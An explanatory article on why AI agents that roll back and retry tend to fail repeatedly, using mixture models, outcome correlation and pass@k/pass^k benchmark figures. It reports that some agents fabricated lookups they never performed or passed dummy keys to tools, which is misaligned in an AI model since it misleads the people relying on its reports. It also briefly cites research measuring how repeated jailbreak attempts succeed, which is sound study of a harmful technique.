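# Retrying after rollback: why repeated attempts by AI agents fail together, and what limits resampling

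## What does an agent gain by rolling back and trying again?

Rollback and retry is a way of recovering from errors. A system saves its state as it works, returns to a saved state when something goes wrong, and redoes the work from there. Databases have used this method for decades, and developers now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, such as editing files and running commands. How much a retry helps depends mostly on why the first attempt failed. If the cause remains after the rollback, the retry will tend to fail too.

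### Models, steps and checkpoints

A large language model takes a stretch of text, its context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here "all". Random sampling picks each token in proportion to its probability, so "the" turns up about one time in three. A setting called temperature changes how often sampling picks less likely tokens. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly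 greedy. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely. The software adds the chosen token to the context and the procedure repeats.

An agent puts such a model in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and an action, and the surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the context for the next turn. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as one such turn, with one piece of reasoning and one action. An attempt is a run of steps from a given starting state to success or failure. Each action changes what the model reads next, so two attempts from the same start can diverge widely.

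A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's context and its environment, meaning the files and anything else its actions can change. Rollback restores both and discards whatever came after. In a plain retry, the same model starts again with the same prompt and no record of the failure. In an informed retry, it also receives an account of what went wrong, such as a transcript or a short written lesson. Both kinds of retry need a verifier to judge the result, which may be a set of tests, a fixed rule, another model or a person.

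*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a rollback system and describes a coding agent that used it to recover from a mistake. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and then catalogue a set of image files without changing the six deliberately malformed test files among them. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six files with valid images. The agent then rolled back to the checkpoint just before the catalogue step, which restored the six files and kept the repairs that a restart from scratch would have lost. On the second attempt, it chose the right setting and met every requirement.

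This was an informed retry, because the system had added a note to the restored context about the damage. Without the note, the context would have been identical to what it was before the mistake. The rollback repaired the damage, but it is unclear whether rollback alone would have led to a better choice, since an agent without rollback had picked the same wrong setting in a separate run of the same task.

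### The usual calculation

Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) states this formula for agents that clear the failed attempt from their context before each retry. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5, the chance of at least one success is 0.875 in three attempts and 0.97 in five. With p = 0.3, it is 0.83 in five attempts and 0.99 in thirteen, so by this formula a dozen retries would make an agent that fails seven times in ten reliable. The formula keeps p constant, so after four failures in a row, the fifth attempt has the same chance of success as the first.

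Real agents fall well short of this. Yang compared the formula with published results for USEagent, a software-engineering agent, which solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five separate attempts. The formula predicts 86.7% for five attempts. For OpenHands, another coding agent, it predicts 79.0%, but the actual figure was 44.1%.

The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, that the verifier detects every failure and raises no false alarms, and that rollback restores everything.

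Greedy decoding breaks the assumption that each retry is a fresh draw. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it makes the same model generate an identical string from an identical context, so a plain retry would repeat the failure if the environment responded as before. In practice, though, rounding differences in graphics chips alter the output even at temperature zero, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ACRFence*. Zhuang and colleagues used greedy decoding to run 656 combinations of task, model and recovery strategy three times each, and in a quarter of the combinations the three runs did not all end the same way. Some of that variation may have come from tools and timing rather than from the model.

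Random sampling supplies new tokens on each attempt, but new tokens do not guarantee a reasonable chance of success. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), which analyzes retries within a chain of steps, assumes that attempts at a step are independent and identically distributed given the complete history up to that step. Stated this way, the assumption is hard to fault for a plain retry, because the rollback has erased the failed attempt and the random numbers are new.

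Each starting state has its own success rate, θ, which is the chance that one attempt from that state succeeds. θ is usually unknown, so people set p to an average over many tasks. When some tasks are much harder than others, using an average makes the formula's answer too high. Yang attributes the shortfall of USEagent and OpenHands to this overestimate.

An agent can misjudge whether an attempt failed. If a verifier accepts a wrong result, the retries end too early. An action can also succeed but look like a failure. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a payment that goes through although the response is lost, so a retry pays twice.

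Rollback also rarely restores everything. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, rewinding undoes edits made with the agent's editing tools but not changes that shell commands made to files. If the agent in the astronomy example had run the catalogue program from the shell and then relied on this kind of rewind, the six files would have stayed overwritten.

A local checkpoint cannot undo effects on outside services. Zheng and colleagues tested this with simulated services, including a bank that recognised repeated payments by their reference numbers. In their scenario, an agent transfers money, crashes, and returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer. It then sends the money again under a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Duplicate actions occurred in all ten of their trials with restoration and in none of the ten without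 it.

### Chance failure and systematic failure

Even with a perfect verifier and a perfect rollback, the value of a retry depends on θ, the probability that an attempt from the restored state succeeds. A chance failure occurs in a state from which most attempts succeed. The agent sampled an unlucky token, went down a poor path, and would probably not do so again. A systematic failure has a cause that is still present on the retry, so θ is low. If θ is 0.9, a single retry will usually succeed, but if θ is 0.02, even thirty retries will more likely than not all fail. Many states presumably lie somewhere in between, and the agent can't tell from a single failure which kind of state it is in.

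One cause of systematic failure is a misread instruction. Rolling back leaves the prompt unchanged, including whatever made it easy to misread. The misreading can also happen before an agent starts work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In ten of them, a managing agent had given its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. Rolling the team back to a point after the handover would only have produced another attempt at the wrong task.

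An agent that is missing a fact has much the same problem. Wang and colleagues traced about a quarter of their failed runs to a fabrication, such as a lookup the agent never performed or a dummy access key it passed to a tool. A second attempt may invent a different value, but it has no more information than the first. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents and likewise found that epistemic errors (roughly, errors in what the agent took to be true) predominated.

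Sometimes a model lacks the skill a task requires, and retrying then helps very little. Sampling mostly chooses among the model's likely continuations, so when a correct solution has almost no probability, repeated attempts usually produce different wrong answers.

The remaining cause is specific to rollback. If the error happened before the checkpoint, restoring the checkpoint restores the error. This is a serious risk because agents go wrong early, well before the signs appear. In half of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, but half of the runs showed no sign of trouble until around step 16. A checkpoint from step 10 of a typical run would therefore contain the mistake but show no sign of it. The study's seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, have since been superseded, so the exact step numbers may have shifted.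 Ordinary programs run the same risk. In *The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State*, Chandra and Chen (2002) studied how the choice of recovery system affects the chance of saving a program's state after a fault has corrupted it.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had spread to shared state that a local restore does not reach.

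These figures should be treated with some caution, because a language model did the annotation and nobody reran the agents to see what a restore would have done. The sample also contains only failures, mostly from question-answering tasks. Still, if the split is roughly right, rollback followed by a plain retry addresses only a minority of the failures it is supposed to repair.

### The same distinction in ordinary software

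Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, analysed failures of Tandem Computers' fault-tolerant machines and conjectured that most faults in production software are "soft", meaning that a failed operation will usually work if the program is reset and the operation is repeated. Gray called such faults Heisenbugs, because they go away when a programmer looks at them. Faults that recur on every retry were called Bohrbugs, because they are solid like Bohr's atom.

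The reasoning behind the conjecture is that design reviews, trial releases and months of use catch the bugs that strike every time. The remaining bugs need a rare coincidence, such as a lost signal or two processes colliding at a bad moment, which is unlikely to recur on a retry because the circumstances are slightly different. Gray supported this with error logs from the print-queue software of several dozen systems. When one process detected a fault and stopped, a twin process repeated the operation. Only one of the 132 software faults also stopped the twin.

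Tandem's engineers had also worked hard to make the other two assumptions true. Each process checked its own data and stopped at the first sign of error, and a transaction mechanism undid any half-finished changes. Gray also saw that two processors executing the same instructions in lockstep offer no protection against a software bug, because both fail in the same way. Greedy decoding from a restored context has nearly the same limitation, because it mostly repeats the earlier attempt.

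In 2000 Subhachandra Chandra and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan tested the conjecture in *Whither Generic Recovery from Application Faults?* and found nearly the opposite. They examined reports of 139 serious bugs in the open-source Apache web server, GNOME desktop and MySQL database. Depending on the program, 72–87% of the bugs were unrelated to conditions outside it and would recur on every retry. One release of Apache, for example, crashed whenever it received a very long web address. Only 5–14% came from temporary conditions, such as unlucky timing, that a retry would probably avoid. The rest depended on outside conditions likely to persist, such as a full disk.

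The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gray counted failures of mature, heavily tested software in the field. Chandra and Chen counted distinct bugs in public reports, which may omit crashes that nobody can reproduce. They also judged from the reports whether a retry would help, rather than running one.

They also reexamined a 1993 study of Tandem's operating system, in which backup processes had recovered from 82% of software faults. Many of those recoveries happened because the backup started from a different state or never repeated the task that had caused the crash. When they excluded these cases and the faults that the backup system itself had introduced, the share that a true retry could survive fell to 29%.

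An agent's failures probably resemble the Apache crash more often than the print-queue faults. Gray's argument assumes that a long period of testing has already removed the failures that recur, but nobody has tested an agent on the particular job it has just started. Sampling gives an agent a source of variation that Apache lacked, so some of the agent's failures will be due to chance. But a misread instruction is much more like the long web address, because it will still be there on the next attempt.

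## How much does one failure lower the odds of the next attempt?

A single failure is evidence that an agent is stuck rather than unlucky, but it isn't proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the success rate θ varies from one state to another.

### Why failures predict failures

Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, gives an example in which half of an agent's tasks have a success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Out of 100 tasks, the first attempt completes 45 easy ones and 5 hard ones on average, leaving 5 easy and 45 hard. A second attempt at those 50 tasks completes about 4.5 of each kind, or 9 in total. The success rate drops from 50% to 18%, although no task has become harder.

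Now suppose every task had a success rate of 0.5. The first round would still complete 50 tasks, but the second would complete 25 of the remaining 50. The average success rate alone is not enough to tell these two situations apart.

Statisticians have long known this effect from studies of populations. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) discusses released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. This decline can appear without any former prisoner becoming less likely to reoffend, if there are two groups, "the reformed and the incorrigible", each with a constant risk. The incorrigible reoffend early, so the people who remain are mostly reformed. With retries, the easy tasks succeed early and drop out, leaving the hard ones.

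Both examples assume that each starting state has its own success rate θ, and that attempts from that state are independent given θ. Outcomes still correlate because the person running the agent does not know θ, and each failure makes a low value more likely. If that person knew that θ was 0.1, the next attempt would have a 10% chance of success regardless of earlier outcomes.

This is a mixture model, which Bay and Yearick (2026) justify in *When More Sampling Hurts* with a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. The theorem needs only two assumptions. The first is that the order of the outcomes carries no information, so a failure followed by a success is as likely as a success followed by a failure. The second is that the attempts could continue indefinitely. If both hold, the outcomes behave as if chance had first picked a value of θ and each attempt had then succeeded independently with probability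 θ. Plain retries should fit this model fairly well, because no attempt has any record of the others.

### Putting a number on it

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The average outcome is s, the mean of θ over all states, and the variance of a single outcome is s(1 − s). From a state with success rate θ, two attempts both succeed with probability θ², so over all states this happens with probability E[θ²], the mean of θ². The covariance of the two outcomes is E[θ²] − s², which is the variance of θ. Dividing by the variance of a single outcome gives the outcome correlation:

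ρ = Var(θ) / [s(1 − s)].

Bay and Yearick use this definition, and *Continue or Restart?* (2026) applies the same statistic, the intraclass correlation, to repeated runs of coding agents. The correlation is 0 when every state has the same success rate and 1 when every state either always succeeds or always fails. It cannot be negative, because a variance cannot be negative.

The chance that a retry succeeds follows in a few lines. A failure followed by a success has probability (1 − θ)θ from a given state, which averages to s − E[θ²] over all states. A first attempt fails with probability 1 − s. Dividing one by the other, and replacing E[θ²] with Var(θ) + s², gives the chance that a plain retry succeeds after one failure:

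(s − E[θ²]) / (1 − s) = s − Var(θ)/(1 − s) = s(1 − ρ).

One failure therefore removes a fraction ρ of the original chance of success. In Huang's example, the variance of θ is 0.16 and s(1 − s) is 0.25, so ρ is 0.64. The retry's chance of success is 36% of the original 0.5, or 18%, which matches the result from counting tasks.

The same reasoning gives the agent a chance of s + ρ(1 − s) on a task it has just completed. This is ρ higher than its chance on a task it has just failed, s(1 − ρ). In Huang's example, the two chances are 82% and 18%.

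In *RetryRoute*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result that also covers every later retry. Each further failure lowers the chance of success by Var(θ)/(1 − mean of θ), with the variance and mean taken over only the states still unsolved. The reduction is zero only if those states all have the same θ. A plain retry is therefore never more likely to succeed than the attempt before it. Cui and colleagues also found that retries by image-editing models succeed 17–53% as often as first tries, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.47 to 0.83.

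ρ depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. If Huang's agent received only the easy half of the tasks, its ρ would be zero, although the agent would be the same. A ρ measured on a benchmark is therefore a guide to a real job only if the job has a similar spread of easy and hard tasks.

### A worked example

Most steps in an agent's work are presumably routine, with a few that it finds very difficult. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of steps are ordinary, with θ = 0.95, and 20% are hard, with θ = 0.05. Then:

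s = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

Var(θ) = 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.05)² = 0.1296

ρ = 0.1296 / (0.77 × 0.23) ≈ 0.73

s(1 − ρ) ≈ 0.21

A single failure cuts the chance of success from 77% to 21%. Out of 1,000 steps, 230 fail on the first attempt, 40 of them ordinary and 190 hard. Hard steps make up a fifth of all steps but 83% of the failures. The second attempt completes 38 of the 40 ordinary steps and about 9.5 of the 190 hard ones, or 21% of the 230 steps retried.

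About 182 steps have failed twice, and only two of them are ordinary. The third attempt succeeds 6% of the time. By this point, retries have fixed nearly all the chance failures, so almost all the remaining failures are systematic.

Within three attempts, the agent completes 82.8% of steps. The usual formula, with p = 0.77, gives 98.8%. The agent would need 55 attempts per step to reach that figure.

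The error from assuming independent attempts grows when steps follow one another. If a job has ten such steps in a row and all must succeed, the agent finishes 0.77^10 of the time, or 7%, without retries. With up to three attempts at each step, it finishes 15% of the time, while the usual formula, which treats attempts as independent, gives 88%.

Most of the jobs that finish have no hard steps. The chance that a ten-step job has none is 0.8^10, or 11%, and with retries the agent nearly always completes such a job. A single hard step lowers the chance of completion to about 14%.

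This calculation assumes that hard steps are scattered at random over the jobs, but they could be concentrated in a few. In the extreme case, 80% of jobs contain only ordinary steps and 20% contain only hard ones. The agent would then finish 48% of jobs without retries and 80% with them. The values of s and ρ for a single step are the same as before, so they do not fully determine how much retries help over a long job. That also depends on whether the hard steps occur together.

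### When success rates cover a whole range

Real states do not fall neatly into two kinds. A common way to describe a continuous spread of success rates is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to

θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1).

The mean is s = α/(α + β). A small α puts many states close to θ = 0, and a small β puts many close to θ = 1. Bay and Yearick show that the outcome correlation is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). If an agent makes several attempts from each state, the number of successes per state follows a beta-binomial distribution.

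The effect of repeated failure is easy to work out. A state with success rate θ fails m times in a row with probability (1 − θ)^m. Multiplying the density by this factor adds m to β and changes nothing else. After m failures, the next attempt therefore succeeds with probability

α / (α + β + m).

For m = 1 this equals s(1 − ρ). If α and β are both 1, every value of θ is equally likely, and the chance of success is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two, and so on. After ten attempts, one task in eleven is still unsolved, compared with about one in a thousand if the attempts were independent and had the same starting chance.

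If attempts are independent, each one solves the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so the unsolved share falls exponentially. Under the Beta distribution, the unsolved share eventually follows a power law, falling in proportion to k^(−α), where k is the number of attempts. This decline is extremely slow when α is small. Bay and Yearick point out that halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts.

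Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already derived this power law for language models and fitted it to published results on mathematics and coding problems. (Levi's β is α here, because that paper applies the Beta distribution to the failure probability.) The fitted exponent was typically about 0.35, so each halving of the unsolved share takes about seven times as many attempts.

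On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − θ)^k, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how a power law still arises across many problems. After k attempts, the model has probably solved every problem whose θ is well above 1/k. The unsolved problems are mostly those with θ around 1/k or lower, so the long-run rate depends on how many of these there are, and the easy and middling problems don't affect it. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of θ near zero behaves like θ^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only then.

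They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts used for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce output it should refuse. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law, because repeated jailbreaking succeeded faster than any power law would allow. The theory predicts this exception, since every prompt worked on that model within the available number of attempts, leaving no group of prompts with very low success rates to slow the curve.

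s and ρ determine the chance of success on the first retry but not on later ones. The table gives the share of steps still unsolved for three mixes with the same average success rate of 0.77. The two-kinds column is the worked example above. The Beta column uses α ≈ 0.28 and β ≈ 0.08, which give the same ρ of 0.73.

| Attempts | All steps alike | Two kinds of step | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
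| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 16.1% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| 30 | under 0.001% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 5.8% |

For the first ten attempts, the two-kinds and Beta columns are so close that it would be hard to tell them apart with real data. By a hundred attempts they differ by a factor of about 50. When there are only two kinds of step, the chance of success on a retry never falls below 5%, so enough retries should eventually succeed, whereas under the Beta distribution the chance keeps falling towards zero.

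This makes it risky to predict the result of many attempts from the results of a few. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic scales. One group of problems can dominate the early part and another group the later part, so the early slope may not hold. They instead fitted a beta-binomial distribution to the number of successes on each problem. When checked against results from 10,000 attempts per problem, its predictions were much more accurate than those of earlier methods.

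The Beta distribution is still a convenient assumption, and there is no deep reason the difficulty of an agent's tasks should follow it. Whether it does hardly matters for one or two retries but matters a great deal for thirty.

### States from which no attempt succeeds

The Beta distribution allows success rates very close to zero but gives no weight to zero itself. Suppose that a share π₀ of states has θ = 0. Retries can never rescue these, so as k grows, the share of states with at least one success approaches

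1 − π₀

and never exceeds it. Bay and Yearick prove this for any mix of success rates, and Levi's formula includes a constant for the same purpose.

In the worked example, changing θ for the hard steps from 0.05 to 0 makes little difference at first. Three attempts complete 80.0% of steps instead of 82.8%. After a hundred attempts, however, the agent is still at 80% instead of 99.9%. π₀ sets this ceiling, while a high ρ only slows progress. In the original example, ρ is 0.73 and the agent would still complete every step eventually.

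It is hard to tell from data whether a ceiling exists. In an experiment in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, language models had 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem. They solved every base 10 addition problem but left an average of 40% of base 7 multiplication problems unsolved. Some of those may well be impossible for the model, but a model would also fail all 32 attempts at a problem with θ = 0.09 about one time in twenty.

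In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models had eight attempts each at 280 chains of programming requests, and none of them solved 19 of the chains. This is better evidence of a hard core of tasks because ten different models failed, though eight attempts per model is not many.

A θ of exactly zero usually requires a cause outside the model, such as a missing password or a faulty test that rejects correct work, because a model that samples at random gives most possible outputs at least a tiny probability. In practice, a θ of one in a million is little different, since no sensible number of retries will help.

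### When attempts are not independent even given the state

All these results assume that once θ is known, one attempt has no bearing on the next. Bay and Yearick tested this using records of a small language model attempting each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five separate sessions. If something about a session affected all its attempts, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions more than chance would explain. The estimated correlation from this source was barely above zero, at 0.0007, so almost all the correlation came from differences between problems.

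That strongly supports the model when the attempts are sampled answers to a question, but less strongly when they are made by agents, which also have tools, accumulated context and an environment. An agent's attempts can depend on one another in several ways.

Greedy decoding is the simplest case, because it can make the second attempt an exact copy of the first. Each state's θ is then either 0 or 1, so ρ is 1 and the formula s(1 − ρ) correctly gives a retry no chance of success. In practice, two runs amount to one attempt unless they diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measure divergence by finding the first token at which two runs of the same task differ.

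Caching can have the same effect even when the model samples at random. Some software stores the response to a request and returns it when an identical request arrives. A plain retry sends an identical request, so it may receive the failed answer again. Storing only the processed prompt, to save computation, does not cause this problem, because the model still samples a new answer. Huang notes that restoring the prompt and workspace does not show that the model provider has also cleared its caches.

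Retained context is more interesting, because here the failure can change the chance of success as well as reveal it. Yang models an agent that keeps the failed attempt in its context. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later one with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within k attempts is then

p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(k − 1)].

Yang applied this to published results for Verdent, a coding agent that resolved 76.1% of a set of real software issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have resolved 98.6%. Assuming the three attempts shared one context, Yang calculated that p₁ was 0.113. If that is right, leaving a failed attempt in the context cut the success rate from 76% to 11%.

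This conclusion goes further than the data allow. Yang chose p₁ to match the single remaining figure, so the close fit doesn't test the theory. The mixture model can match the same two figures without assuming any harm from the context. A Beta distribution with an average success rate of 0.761 and a ρ of about 0.81 also gives 81.2% within three attempts. If that model is right, the retries mostly failed because the remaining issues were hard. Yang's model leaves out differences in task difficulty, although Yang uses them to explain the shortfall of two other agents.

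Economists have faced this problem too. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, considers why people who have experienced an event, such as unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. One explanation is that the event itself raises their risk. Another is that people differ in lasting ways, and the event is evidence that a person was already at high risk.

A curve of success against the number of attempts cannot show whether the attempts are correlated or the tasks just differ in difficulty. Levi showed this with a second model, in which attempts are correlated and each new one counts for less than the one before. In one version, a hundred attempts are worth only about five independent ones. For large numbers of attempts, this model matched the published curves about as well as differences in difficulty did. A better test would compare plain retries with retries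 that keep the context, starting both from the same failed states. Any difference between the two groups would be due to the context.

Dependence of this kind can also help. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) analyses a model that has several approaches to a problem and may switch to another after a failure. Suppose there are two approaches, one that works 80% of the time and one that never works, and the model starts with either at random. If it picks at random again after a failure, as in a plain retry, it succeeds within two attempts 64% of the time. If it remembers its first approach and sticks to it, it succeeds 48% of the time. If it always switches, it succeeds 80% of the time. The three cases differ only in what the model does after a failure. This is also why Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods such as self-reflection, in which a model reviews its own mistake, from their predictions.

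Finally, a fault in the environment can outlast a rollback. If the fault is permanent, such as a tool the agent lacks permission to use, it is part of the state and the mixture model applies, with a low θ. If the fault is temporary, the order and timing of attempts matter, so the mixture model no longer holds. For example, during a ten-minute outage of an outside service, five retries in quick succession will all fail, but θ may be high again once the service returns. Waiting before the next retry may then help more than making several in quick succession.

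## What do pass@k and pass^k tell you about a retry?

Benchmark reports rarely give the spread of success rates across tasks, but many give pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Readers can use either measure at k = 2, together with the average success rate, to calculate how often a plain retry succeeds after a failure.

### Where the two measures come from

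pass@k comes from research on models that write programs. A model writes k programs for a problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of them passes a set of tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit the measure to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, and added a better way of estimating it. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

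The usual formula would give a success rate of nearly 100% for a hundred samples, but the problems varied widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues show three example problems, which a single sample solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A hundred attempts at the third would all fail about 61% of the time.

pass^k is more recent. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed it for customer service, where an agent usually gets one chance with each customer and has to be dependable. In their benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants to return a purchase or change a flight, for example. The agent must follow the company's rules, and its attempt passes only if it leaves the company's database in the correct final state and gives the customer the required information. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, had an average success rate of 61.2% on the retail tasks, but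 its pass^8 was below 25%.

The two notations are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites this pass^8 result as a "pass@8" of 25%. GPT-4o's pass@8 must be at least 61.2%, its success rate on a single attempt, because extra attempts can't lower the chance of at least one success.

### Estimating them from repeated attempts

Suppose an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of those attempts. C(n − c, k) of the choices contain only failures, and C(c, k) contain only successes. The estimates for the task are therefore

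pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. For a task with three successes in eight attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or 0.64, and pass^2 is 3/28, or 0.11. At k = 1, both measures equal the average success rate.

When each task is attempted exactly k times (n = k), pass@k is the share of tasks with at least one success, and pass^k is the share with no failures. *Claw-Eval* (2026) defines them this way. Subtracting pass^k from pass@k gives the share of tasks with mixed results, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) classifies as "inconsistently solved".

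Chen and colleagues warn against estimating pass@k by putting the observed success rate c/n into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. This draws attempts with replacement, so the same failure can count twice, and the estimate is too low on average. In the example above, it gives 0.61 instead of 0.64.

Averaging over tasks first and then raising the average to a power causes a much larger error. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, 0.612^8 is about 2%, less than a tenth of the actual pass^8. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k is never below the average raised to the power k when attempts at a task share a success rate that varies between tasks. It recommends treating a large difference between the two as a warning that repeated attempts are not independent. Averaging first overstates pass@k, which is the error in the usual retry formula.

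### Two agents with the same average

Agent A succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. A benchmark that reports only pass@1 would score both at 0.6.

For agent A, pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or 0.936, and pass^3 is 0.6³, or 0.216. For agent B, both are 0.6. If the first attempt fails, a retry succeeds 60% of the time for agent A and never for agent B.

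People who write about reliability generally prefer agent B. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that an agent is easier to debug and to deploy with safeguards if it fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks than if it fails unpredictably. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* treats a low pass^k relative to pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

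That is a fair criticism for a single unsupervised run. For rollback, a wide gap between pass@k and pass^k is good news, because it means many of the failures are due to chance. This holds only with a reliable verifier. Without one, agent A is no better than agent B.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k is a poor way to compare agents with different average success rates. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time can only have a small gap when k is small, even if a retry would fix every failure. The success rate of a retry is a better guide, and it can be derived in two lines.

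### Getting the retry rate from published scores

The chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is the chance that the first does, plus the chance that the second does, minus the chance that both do. So

pass@2 = 2 × pass@1 − pass^2.

The increase from pass@1 to pass@2 is the chance that the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. Dividing it by the chance that the first fails gives

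retry success after one failure = (pass@2 − pass@1) / (1 − pass@1).

Both formulas assume only that the two attempts have the same average success rate, so they apply to a plain retry but not to an informed one. They hold even if attempts are not independent and some tasks are harder than others. Replacing pass@2 with pass@k gives the share of first-attempt failures that would be solved within k − 1 retries. For agent A, that share is 84% with two retries.

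Pass@k and pass^k can be fairly compared only if both come from the same configuration. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. If a report gives the best figure for each, the difference between them is partly due to the change in temperature.

Some reports give a ratio instead. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1. Dividing pass^2 by pass@1 would give the chance that an agent repeats a success. A reader could multiply that ratio by pass@1 to recover pass^2, then calculate the retry rate from pass^2 and pass@1. The ratio at k = 3 does not determine the retry rate exactly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* points out that many papers report only pass@1, commonly from a single run.

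### Bank-World

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gives enough detail to do the calculation for four recent models: Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model attempted each of 50 tasks eight times in simulated banks, such as settling a loan or dividing assets between partners. In half of the tasks, the agent works from a single assignment, while in the rest it also deals with a simulated manager who supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement.

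The first two columns of figures below are Rupawalla's, and the other two follow from the formulas above.

| Tasks | Model | pass@1 | pass^2 | pass@2 | Retry success after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | Gemini | 38.5% | 24.4% | 52.6% | 23% |
| Single-turn | Opus | 42.0% | 32.7% | 51.3% | 16% |
| Single-turn | Grok | 34.0% | 16.4% | 51.6% | 27% |
| Single-turn | Sol | 55.0% | 44.1% | 65.9% | 24% |
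| Multi-turn | Gemini | 36.5% | 20.3% | 52.7% | 26% |
| Multi-turn | Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% | 58.4% | 26% |
| Multi-turn | Grok | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 32% |
| Multi-turn | Sol | 42.5% | 36.3% | 48.7% | 11% |

In every row, the retry succeeds less often than the first attempt, but the size of the drop varies widely. On multi-turn tasks, Grok's chance of success falls only from 36.5% on the first attempt to 32% on the retry, an outcome correlation ρ of 0.12. Sol's falls from 42.5% to 11%, a ρ of 0.75. Sol's success rate is therefore six points higher than Grok's with one attempt but eight points lower when each gets one retry.

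This is because Grok had mixed results on 22 of the 25 multi-turn tasks and failed every attempt on the other three, while Sol had mixed results on only nine. Sol passed all eight attempts on five tasks and failed all eight on eleven, so it is closer to agent B. After a success, Sol succeeds again 85% of the time, compared with 44% for Grok.

Further retries widen the difference. The same counts give Grok a 27% chance of success after two failures and Sol a 4% chance. With up to seven retries, Grok would recover from 81% of its first-attempt failures and Sol from 23%.

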